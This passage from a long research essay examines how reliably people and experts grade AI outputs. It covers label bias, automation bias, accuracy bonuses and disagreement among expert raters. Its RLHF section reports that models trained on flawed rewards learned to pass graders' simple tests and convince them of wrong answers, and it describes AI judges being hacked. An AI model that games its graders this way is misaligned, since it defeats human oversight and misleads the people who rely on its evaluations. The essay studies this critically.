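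*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found a weaker result. The researchers paid 254 people a flat $2 each to read one of two very short stories. Claude had written both, but the page credited Claude, an invented American writer called J. Taylor, or nobody. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with the AI's and 4.37 with none, but the differences were not statistically significant. Readers had clearly noticed the label, since they guessed that the story took J. Taylor about 148 minutes to write and Claude 6.

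The two literary experiments are compatible. The 0.20-point gap between J. Taylor and Claude has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.24 to 0.64, which does not rule out an effect as large as the one Haverals and Martin measured. The tasks also differed. A slight preference for one name can decide a close choice between two texts shown side by side, whereas someone who rates a single story has nothing to compare it with. Averages may also hide different reactions among readers. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, people who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story under Claude's name than under J. Taylor's, but people who liked AI showed no difference. A panel's label bias might therefore depend on whom the developer recruits.

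### When a preference counts as bias

Length, citations and the author's name can be evidence of quality, so a grader who is swayed by them isn't necessarily biased. Longer answers often contain more information, citations let a reader check a claim, and some authors are more reliable than others.

In Blankson's (2026) survey, *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses*, 52 unpaid physicians ranked anonymous answers to questions from a Reddit medical forum. They ranked GPT-4's answer above a verified physician's in 118 of 150 comparisons. They might have recognised better medical advice, or they might have preferred complete, tidy prose to a doctor's quick forum post. The survey cannot separate these explanations because it did not match the answers for length or style. In Shekar and colleagues' study, where AI and human answers were of similar length,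 physicians who didn't know the source had no significant preference, though this may be because the study used an older model.

A little probability theory shows when a label deserves some weight. Suppose a grader's impression of an answer is partly noise, and let r be the share of the variation in impressions that reflects real differences in quality. If quality and noise are normally distributed, the best estimate of an answer's quality is

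r × impression + (1 − r) × average quality of answers from that source

If human answers average 7, AI answers average 6 and r is 0.5, a grader should score the same text half a point higher when it is labelled human. A grader who could verify everything would have an r of 1 and should ignore the label. On this account, experts should need labels less than lay readers, because they can judge more from the content.

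But what is reasonable for a reader can still distort an evaluation. A developer usually wants to know how good the AI's answers are, but the scores will partly reflect what graders already believed. Suppose the model improves until its answers also average 7, while graders still expect 6. They will give it 6.5 on average, so the results will show only half of the improvement. Similarly, if graders believe longer answers are better, a model's scores will rise when it writes longer answers that add nothing.

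To show bias, then, an experiment has to change the feature while keeping whatever the feature is normally evidence of.

| Feature | Why it can be real evidence | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A longer answer may cover more | The points the answer makes, or, if graders judge only accuracy, the number of errors |
| Confident wording | A writer who knows the subject has reason to sound sure | The claims. If they change, someone must count the real errors in each version |
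| Citations | They let the reader check | The claims and the look of the references, while their existence or relevance varies |
| Source label | Some authors are more reliable | The whole text, the task and the kind of grader, with labels assigned at random |

Only the label studies on the public and on readers of fiction meet the standard in the last row, and none of them used experts. Hou and colleagues built a suitable test for citations but tried it only on AI judges. They scrambled the titles in an answer's reference list, or changed the years, and left the answer unchanged. Giving physicians or researchers the same altered lists would show whether they notice the errors when they have no particular reason to look for them.

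Hiding the source of an answer is easier than running any of these experiments, and it seems to work at least on lay readers. Members of the public in Shekar and colleagues' study guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer and were right about half the time. Experts who use a model every day may recognise its style, which is a reason to put all the answers into one format, as Ben Shitrit and colleagues did. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies in which people judged medical AI. Only 41 stated that the graders did not know the source, 20 let them know it, and 80 gave no information.

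## Do people catch more AI errors when they are paid to be right?

When a reviewer's job is to check an AI's suggestions, the reviewer necessarily knows where they came from. Much annotation works this way, because correcting a draft label is usually quicker than writing one. The reviewer can err by accepting a wrong suggestion or changing a right one. Suppose an AI labels 100 documents and gets 20 wrong, and a reviewer corrects 12 of those but also changes 4 of the 80 right labels. The reviewer has accepted 8 of the 20 wrong labels, a false positive rate of 40%, and spoiled 5% of the right ones. Of the 100 final labels, 88 are correct. Someone who approved everything without looking would have got 80 correct, so overall accuracy can look respectable even when a reviewer catches no errors.

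Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to the medical review *Augmentation or erosion*. It can arise because the suggestion acts as an anchor. Accepting the suggestion also saves effort, since agreeing takes one click and disagreeing may mean finding the right answer. Some people also trust machines, or assume that an odd-looking value must have a logic behind it. A bonus should mainly counter the urge to save effort. Even an incentive of a month's income did not weaken anchoring in Nairobi, and a reviewer who trusts the AI may think agreeing with it is the best way to earn the bonus.

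Beck and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Karën Fort and Benoît Sagot, which found that the remaining errors are more systematic when people correct machine labels than when they label from scratch. Averaging over more reviewers therefore removes less of the error.

### Checking emissions figures

Beck and colleagues tested whether a bonus for correct answers helps people catch AI errors. They recruited 2,784 US residents on Prolific and showed each of them ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a suggestion, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and participants judged whether it was correct. (Scopes are categories of emissions, such as those from a company's own operations or from its suppliers.) The researchers wrote the suggestions by hand, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on the same task. Experts had already established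 the right answers.

The experiment had eight groups because it independently varied three things: whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, whether participants who rejected a suggestion had to enter the correct figure, and whether they were offered a bonus for accuracy. Everyone earned a flat £1.95, and half were also told that the most accurate 10% would receive another £0.75. Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right. About 1,200 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation a week earlier.

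| What differed between participants | Suggestions rejected | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions changed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had to enter the correct figure | Fewer | More | Fewer | 68%, against 66% for the others |
| First three suggestions were wrong | No clear difference | No clear difference | Slightly more, possibly by chance | No clear difference |
| Could win the bonus | Slightly more, not significant | No clear difference | Slightly more, not significant | No improvement |
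| Liked AI and automation | Fewer | More | Fewer | Lower |

The bonus had no consistent effect. With nearly 1,400 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected a gain of two or three percentage points in accuracy. But the incentive was weak. The top 10% won 75 pence, so an average participant could expect 7.5 pence, or about 4% of the flat fee. People who doubted they could reach the top 10% had even less reason to try harder. Beck and colleagues acknowledge this, and also suggest that participants were already doing their best, as some sent messages saying they enjoyed the work.

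The kinds of errors people missed suggest that effort was not the main problem. Participants caught 82% of copying mistakes, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the task's definitions, even though these were at the bottom of every screen. On one table, only 21% of participants accepted a correct suggestion, because they had to know about two methods of accounting for purchased electricity to see that it was right. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a screen whether they got it right or wrong.

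Having to enter the correct figure made people less willing to reject a suggestion, as the effort explanation predicts. They were no less accurate overall, because they also changed fewer right suggestions. The two-point advantage in the table disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. The requirement therefore does harm if accepting wrong suggestions is worse than changing right ones. A developer who uses reviewers to remove false statements from training data would probably rather have them reject too much.

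Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Sceptics caught more errors, and Beck and colleagues warn that AI researchers, who tend to like AI, may miss errors when they evaluate systems themselves. However, most of the scored suggestions were wrong, which favoured participants inclined to reject them. Rejecting all seven would have been 57% accurate, and accepting all seven only 43%. Sceptics also changed more of the correct suggestions, so the same scepticism could lower accuracy with an AI that is right 95% of the time. Attitudes were also not randomly assigned, so sceptics may have differed in other ways.

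The study tested lay workers on one task, with a small financial incentive. No group worked without AI suggestions, so the study cannot show how many of the accepted errors people would have made anyway.

### Other experiments with crowdworkers' pay

Earlier studies of performance pay in crowdwork had mixed results. Beck and colleagues cite Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues (2015) as evidence that it can increase engagement, though more engaged workers are not necessarily more accurate. Aaron Shaw and colleagues (2011) and Ming Yin and colleagues (2013) found no effect. Raising flat pay has not consistently improved label quality either.

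There is still little evidence on this question because few studies vary the reward. *Incentive-Tuning* reviews 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of these, 52 describe a bonus, but researchers mostly used it to make participants take the task seriously. A study that offers everyone the same bonus cannot show what effect the bonus had. Among the few papers that varied the reward, one found that it affected how much people over-relied on the AI, and another found that higher stakes did not change people's trust in a model. These results do not contradict each other, because the tasks and measures differed. The review covers only crowdworkers and ends in November 2023.

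The payment schemes also differ in what they reward. One study paid $5 to anyone who got more than 65% of the answers right, so the payment gave people who were sure of passing no reason to check another answer. Another added 5 cents for each correct prediction and deducted 2 cents for each wrong one. Researchers rarely explained how they chose the amounts.

### When checking does not pay

Even a well-designed accuracy bonus gives people less reason to check as the AI gets better. Let q be the share of suggestions that are wrong, d the share of those that a careful reviewer catches, and f the share of right suggestions that the reviewer mistakenly changes. Compared with accepting everything, checking raises the chance of a correct decision by

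qd − (1 − q)f

If 5% of suggestions are wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of those but wrongly overrides 2% of the right ones, checking raises the share of correct decisions by 0.030 − 0.019 = 0.011 compared with approving everything. A bonus of 50 cents for every correct decision would therefore pay the reviewer only about half a cent more for each careful check. If the reviewer wrongly overrode more than about 3.2% of the right suggestions, checking would earn less than approving everything. A reviewer who approves everything may therefore be responding sensibly to the bonus.

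This calculation treats approving a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one as equally harmful, which they often are not. Someone running an evaluation mainly to find dangerous answers would have to pay more for a caught error than for a correct approval. Beck and colleagues' experiment does not show how people respond when errors are rare.

### Professionals who receive wrong advice

Experts should have a higher d than lay reviewers. Radiology offers the clearest comparisons between reviewers with different levels of experience. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

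In a later experiment (*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as a possible aneurysm (a dangerous bulge in the vessel wall). The last two columns of the table show how often readers rated these scans as unremarkable.

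| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly after a right suggestion | After a wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable without AI | With a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but wrong suggestions still led the most experienced mammogram readers to the wrong rating more than half the time. False findings had no visible effect on the most experienced readers of brain scans. The two results are not directly comparable. The mammogram figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so the drop in accuracy includes any help the right advice gave. The brain scan figures compare false advice with no advice, which measures harm better, but they are based on only 30 readings at each level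 of experience.

Physicians who use language models are also vulnerable to the models' errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025 in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations available to half of the physicians.

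Physicians who received only unaltered recommendations ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received some recommendations with inserted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6). These averages include the three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the second group was right in only about 62% of the cases with inserted errors. The course may have helped, but the trial cannot show this because everyone took it. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the flawed advice left physicians worse off than working alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another experiment on that question, in which Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less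 accurate, and that visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

Inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than errors a model makes itself. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used a model's own errors in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and replaced 23 of their 521 right answers with wrong ones.

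In 48 decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of these. They kept it in 23 of 25 decisions when they judged that none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. The study did not vary the sources at random, so physicians who were already unsure may have found weak support more convincing. Still, the physicians had to assess each source, so their mistakes did not come from skipping that check. They misjudged the evidence, and a bonus for looking at it would not have prevented that.

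Experience with a particular AI tool may affect people differently from experience in the profession. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists disagreed with the AI on 30% of the scans it flagged at first, but on only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the tool was reliable, or they may have started checking it less. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but it is a crude measure of whether radiologists miss the AI's errors.

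### A bonus for radiologists

One large experiment has tested an accuracy bonus on professionals who work with AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists estimated the probability that patients had various conditions visible on a chest X-ray. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Most of the radiologists also took part in a comparison in which a randomly chosen group could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy. Agarwal preregistered this comparison in *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). No laboratory test can settle most of these diagnoses, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five chest specialists.

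The bonus made no detectable difference to accuracy, with or without AI. The average error was 0.221 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among radiologists who saw only the X-ray, the bonus changed the error by 0.000, with a standard error of 0.011, so it could still have reduced the error by up to about a tenth. The bonus also didn't make radiologists spend significantly more time on each patient.

The $120 bonus rewarded small improvements only weakly. A radiologist won it if a random number exceeded her average squared error. If that number was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, reducing her error from 0.12 to 0.10 would have raised her expected pay by $2.40. The radiologists may also have been trying hard already, since they were about as accurate as the ones who had originally diagnosed the same patients at Stanford's hospital.

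The bonus may have made radiologists follow the AI more. Among those who saw no clinical history, the AI's predictions moved estimates 0.054 closer to the AI's for radiologists with a bonus and 0.033 closer for those without one. This difference may be due to chance, since a joint test of all the bonus's effects on agreement with the AI was not significant (p = 0.17). Following the AI more would have been a reasonable strategy, because it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

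In fact, these radiologists gave the AI too little weight on average. Agarwal and colleagues describe how people combine an AI's prediction with their own opinion as

log odds after seeing the AI = b × log strength of the AI's evidence + d × log odds before

where d is now the weight on the radiologist's own opinion. Someone who combined the two correctly would have b and d equal to 1. In the version that best fitted the data for all the conditions the AI could predict, b was 0.26 and d was 1.07. Evidence from the AI that should have multiplied the odds of disease by 10 multiplied them by only about 1.8. The radiologists also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although it was looking at the same X-ray, and so counted some evidence twice.

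As a result, the AI did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy rose when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and fell when the AI was uncertain. This is consistent with the mammogram experiment, because people can give an AI too little weight overall and still follow it when they should not.

No published experiment appears to have given experts and lay people the same wrong AI suggestions, both with and without a bonus for accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues come closest, but they had no lay group. *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (2024) combined three pay schemes with AI assistance among medical students, but the schemes varied whether students earned more for prescribing more treatments or lost money for prescribing too many. They did not reward students for catching the AI's mistakes.

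If knowledge and effort work as the laboratory evidence suggests, a bonus should help both experts and lay people catch copying errors, but it should mainly help experts catch errors that take professional knowledge to recognise. Testing this would be expensive. In a study with equal groups, the difference between the bonus's effects on experts and on lay people has twice the standard error of its average effect. Researchers would therefore need about four times as many participants to detect that difference as to detect an average effect of the same size, and half of them would have to be experts.

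## Does expert judgement hold up when models are trained to please graders?

In the experiments on AI suggestions, researchers wrote the errors by hand or took them from a finished model, so the errors did not depend on who would be checking them. But when a developer trains a model on graders' marks, the model can learn to avoid the errors that graders notice while keeping the ones they miss.

A developer can collect thousands of graders' judgements and adjust a model to all of them. Few of the other things that experts judge are made this way. Radiologists' ratings of earlier X-rays, for example, don't affect how the next one looks. Forgeries and job applications are closer, since their makers want to convince a particular kind of judge, but a forger gets few attempts and seldom learns why one failed.

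The simplest method is to produce several outputs and keep the one that scores highest. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), for example, used one language model to edit a draft in 20 ways and a second to pick the best-written version. Professional writers then compared that version with the original draft. Many developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model is trained to produce more of what the reward model scores highly.

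### How much of a high score is bias

Suppose again that a score is the sum of quality, bias and noise, this time with a bias that varies from one output to the next. If the three parts are independent and normally distributed, a selected output has an expected bias of

excess score × Var(bias) / [Var(quality) + Var(bias) + Var(noise)]

where the excess score is how far the output scored above the average candidate, and the bias is also measured from its average. The fraction is the slope of a regression of bias on score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the corresponding formula for quality, which has Var(quality) on top instead.

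If quality has a variance of 1, bias has a variance of 0.25, and there is no noise, then a fifth of the excess score (0.25/1.25) is bias. An output that scores 2 points above average is about 1.6 points better than average, and graders overrate it by about 0.4. Candidates may become more alike in quality if nearly all of them are competent. If the variance of quality falls to 0.25, half of the excess score is bias, even though the graders are no worse than before.

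Experts who make smaller errors have the same problem later. If their biases are half as large, the variance of bias is 0.0625, and bias makes up only 6% of the excess score among the varied candidates. Among the similar candidates it makes up 20%, the same share as for the less skilled graders among the varied candidates.

The formula also assumes that selection from a fixed pool depends on the score alone. Under these assumptions, choosing a higher score always raises expected quality. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes experiments in which one reward model served as the true standard and others imitated it imperfectly. As optimisation against the imitations continued, true quality rose at first and then fell. One likely reason is that a feature can stop being a sign of quality when it becomes extreme. For example, longer answers may be better up to a point,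 but a model rewarded for length will go past that point.

Quality and bias may also be correlated. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence. If c is the covariance between quality and bias, the share of bias without noise becomes

[Var(bias) + c] / [Var(quality) + Var(bias) + 2c]

If quality has a variance of 1 and bias a variance of 0.25, a correlation of 0.4 between them raises the share due to bias from 20% to 27%, and a correlation of −0.4 lowers it to 6%. As long as quality varies more than bias, selecting for the score cannot lower expected quality, whatever the correlation. When the candidates are so similar that bias varies more than quality, selecting for the score can lower expected quality if the correlation is negative enough.

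The bias discussed so far is that of the person or model that supplied the scores. An expert who sees the selected output later is misled only to the extent that she makes similar errors, and reward models make some errors that people don't. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that certain surface features had an average correlation of 0.36 with reward models' preferences but −0.12 with people's. Outputs that exploit such errors probably won't fool experts. Experts are more at risk from biases they share with the graders whose scores trained the model.

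### Skilled graders with a bonus for accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first direct demonstration of this risk with human graders. Its models had 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by the standards of late 2026, so its figures are no longer a guide to current systems.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The graders were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They could consult the passage and had three minutes to judge the answer. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run the program and write tests for it. Wen and colleagues had dropped the weakest and most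 careless recruits after a practice round.

Wen and colleagues also paid graders for accuracy. A reader earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. A programmer who claimed full confidence earned $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one, while answering "unsure" earned $2. A programmer who thought the chances were even would therefore expect $5 from claiming certainty and only $2 from admitting doubt. This means the programmers' payments were not a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to earn most by stating what they believe. The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a probability. The payments still gave graders good reason to pick the verdict they thought more likely.

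| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF | Wrong verdicts before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on programming, while the models hardly became more accurate. Graders' effort did not drop. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the models were trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

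The programming result shows most clearly how training can defeat a method of checking. In a pilot, graders had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. One of the resulting programs passed every test the grader wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the grader's first test. The trained model also wrote less readable programs, which led graders to rely on tests instead of following the logic.

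When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct outputs instead, accuracy improved and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from training itself. But they did not compare graders of different ability, so the experiment cannot show whether better experts would have avoided being misled.

### How realistic was the training?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The reward model was never given the passage, so its scores could not reflect which answer was right. The model in training was given so little of the passage that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. Training could therefore do little to make its answers more accurate, though it could still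 make them more convincing. In terms of the formula, correctness contributed almost nothing to the differences in score.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the training for the reward based on general chat preferences. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. When they removed the full passage, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The newer model or the reasoning, and not only the full passage, must therefore have helped remove that pattern. They reran only this setting and did not repeat the human study.

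*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that many companies cut long texts to save computing power, and that hiding the passage imitates graders who have no time to check a long article. That fairly describes some grading, but a reward model that is never given the source is an extreme case, and the original paper did not mention hiding the passage.

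The critique is a good reason not to expect 24-point increases from ordinary training, but it weakens the programming result less. About 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a length limit may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect. Whatever the flaws in how the outputs were produced, graders with relevant skills and a bonus for accuracy approved far more of the wrong ones.

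Later work has mostly replaced the human graders with AI judges. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), small models trained to satisfy a judge did not become more accurate, and even the strongest judge came to accept about half of the wrong answers. One of these answers claimed that 5, 8 and 28 add up to 31. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites evidence that errors a model learns from one AI judge can also fool judges from other model families. This evidence does not show whether they also fool human experts, and nobody appears to have repeated Wen and colleagues' experiment with graders of different skill.

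Training on human reactions can help people judge accurately rather than mislead them. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asked people whether a person or an AI had written a text. With no help, they were right 50.2% of the time. Explanations from a model trained on people's actual decisions raised this to 63.8%, compared with 55.2% for the best alternative. Whether training helps or misleads people depends on whether it rewards the model for leading them to the right answer or only for winning their approval.

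### Trained writers change their minds

An expert's advantage can also shrink when nobody has trained the model on graders' marks. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, October 2025) and *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, January 2026) report on an experiment in which 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, competed with AI. Both papers use the same writers and texts, so the later one is not a replication.

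Each writer imitated acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and 20 sample passages. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on the complete books of each of 30 living authors. The writers judged pairs of human and AI excerpts without knowing the source, and never judged their own work. They earned a flat $75 for ten comparisons of quality. Lay readers judged the same pairs. The January paper reports the majority verdict of three experts and five lay readers on each pair.

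| What the judges compared | Experts who preferred the AI text | Lay readers who preferred the AI text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted models | 17.3% | 56.0% | 38.7 points |
| Quality, fine-tuned model | 62.2% | 68.9% | 6.7 points |
| Closeness to the author's style, prompted models | 28.0% | 47.3% | 19.3 points |
| Closeness to the author's style, fine-tuned model | 81.1% | 80.0% | −1.1 points |

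Experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of the comparisons with prompted models, but favoured the AI text after fine-tuning. A revised version of the 2025 paper includes 516 lay readers and analyses individual choices instead of majorities. It found that the gap between experts and lay readers on quality narrowed after fine-tuning but remained statistically significant. Its odds ratios imply that experts chose the prompted AI text about 27% of the time and lay readers about 57%, compared with 58% and 70% after fine-tuning.

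The comparison between prompting and fine-tuning is imperfect. The prompted texts came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned texts came from one model and covered 30. The fine-tuned model also wrote only one excerpt per author, which the researchers paired with three human excerpts, so the 90 comparisons used only 30 AI texts. Still, these differences alone are unlikely to explain a swing this large.

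### Better writing or fewer giveaways?

One explanation is that the experts relied on surface habits of AI prose. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The higher a prompted excerpt scored on the detector, the less the experts liked it, and this link was much weaker among lay readers. After fine-tuning, it largely disappeared. One writer said in an interview that they had been "looking primarily for just readability". The writer already knew by then which texts were the AI's, so hindsight may have affected the answer.

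The statistical evidence for this explanation is limited. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between the detector's score and experts' choices, and all three measured features together accounted for about a quarter. Moreover, clichés are a fault in literary prose, so experts who marked texts down for them were judging quality, even if the clichés also revealed that AI had written the text.

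The other explanation is that the writing improved. Experts agreed more about quality after fine-tuning, with kappa rising from 0.41 to 0.67. If they had lost their usual clues and started guessing, they should have agreed less. They also gave detailed reasons, and different experts sometimes singled out the same image. But their agreement could still come from a shared bias, such as a preference for polished sentences, which works better for judging short excerpts than whole books.

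The model may also have copied. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that fine-tuning can make models reproduce passages of copyrighted books word for word. But Chakrabarty and colleagues did not fine-tune the model on the passages that the writers had to imitate, and they found little overlap between those passages and the AI's versions.

Both main explanations are probably partly true, but preferences alone cannot show how much each contributes, because there is no independent measure of the excerpts' quality. Researchers could remove only the clichés from the prompted texts, or add typical AI phrases to the human ones, and measure how much experts' choices changed. If the original preference depended mostly on phrases that do little harm to a text, the experts' advantage came partly from recognising AI writing.

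### When an expert's advantage lasts

Expertise is most dependable when it lets a grader check something that training cannot change. A pharmacist who looks up every dose will also catch a dangerous one in the next model's answers. But the checks must be thorough. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study ran the code, but the model could easily pass a few simple tests. Experts are also more likely to keep their advantage when outputs still differ widely in quality and training rewards correctness.

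Expert judgement needs measuring again when experts rely on signs that usually accompany quality, such as readable code or a consistent argument, because training can supply the sign and leave the fault in place. Expert verdicts can change without a new model, since the writers reversed theirs on GPT-4o after it was fine-tuned. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) reports that how people prompt a model and organise its work can also markedly change the fiction it produces. It also finds that long fiction remains difficult for AI, so experts may keep an advantage on novels that they have lost on excerpts.

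Experts' standards can also become a training target. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), AI judges preferred model-written sections of academic papers to the expert-written originals in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. The researchers then adjusted the judges' rubrics until the judges favoured the expert writing. If a developer trains a model on those rubrics, a high score on them will be weaker evidence that experts would approve of the model's writing.

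When a task has known correct answers, a developer can test experts and lay graders on fresh errors from the new model and compare their false positive rates with those for the old model. Each group would need to judge roughly 57 wrong outputs from each model to detect a rise from 30% to 48% at two standard errors, and about 700 from each to detect a rise from 30% to 35%. The larger rise is about the size that Wen and colleagues found in programming. Reusing the old model's errors would save work, but the new model may have learned to avoid those errors.

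## Can accuracy be paid for when experts disagree about the right answer?

Testing graders on a new model's errors and paying them a bonus for accuracy both require somebody to know which outputs are wrong. For some AI outputs, well-qualified experts give such different grades that it is unclear whose judgement deserves the bonus. Whether money can help then depends on why the experts disagree.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

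Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. Four models wrote the answers, and the psychiatrists did not know which model wrote each one. They spent 90 minutes together practising with the rubric and discussing their differences. Then each psychiatrist, working alone, scored every answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors.

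The reliability column in the table gives the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than differences between the raters or noise. Researchers conventionally call anything below 0.40 poor.

| Factor | Reliability of one rating | Mean, psychiatrist A | Mean, psychiatrist B | Mean, psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
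| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.27 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

A larger panel would be more reliable. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k raters has a reliability of kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]. To reach a reliability of 0.60, a developer would need 4 psychiatrists to rate active listening and 16 to rate boundaries. But the 16 would only reliably measure the average opinion among psychiatrists. If psychiatrists hold different standards, that average may not match what any of them thinks.

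Reliability can be low even when ratings are close together, because it also falls when the answers hardly differ in quality. Capable models may well have written many answers of similar quality here. Any two of the psychiatrists gave exactly the same score about a third of the time, and a typical rating was about half a point from the average of all three.

Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the experts disagreed most on the topics where safety mattered most. The average deviation was 0.60 points for answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for answers about ADHD. The difference is small, and its p-value of about 0.02 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares one of the highest averages among the ten topics with the lowest.

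### Principle, bias or noise?

In interviews after the ratings, the psychiatrists described different philosophies. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone and was fairly lenient if it could not. Psychiatrist B worried that a safe but cold answer would make a person close the chat and never seek help. Psychiatrist C stressed that advice suited to one culture might be wrong for another, and that an AI has very little information about the person it is advising.

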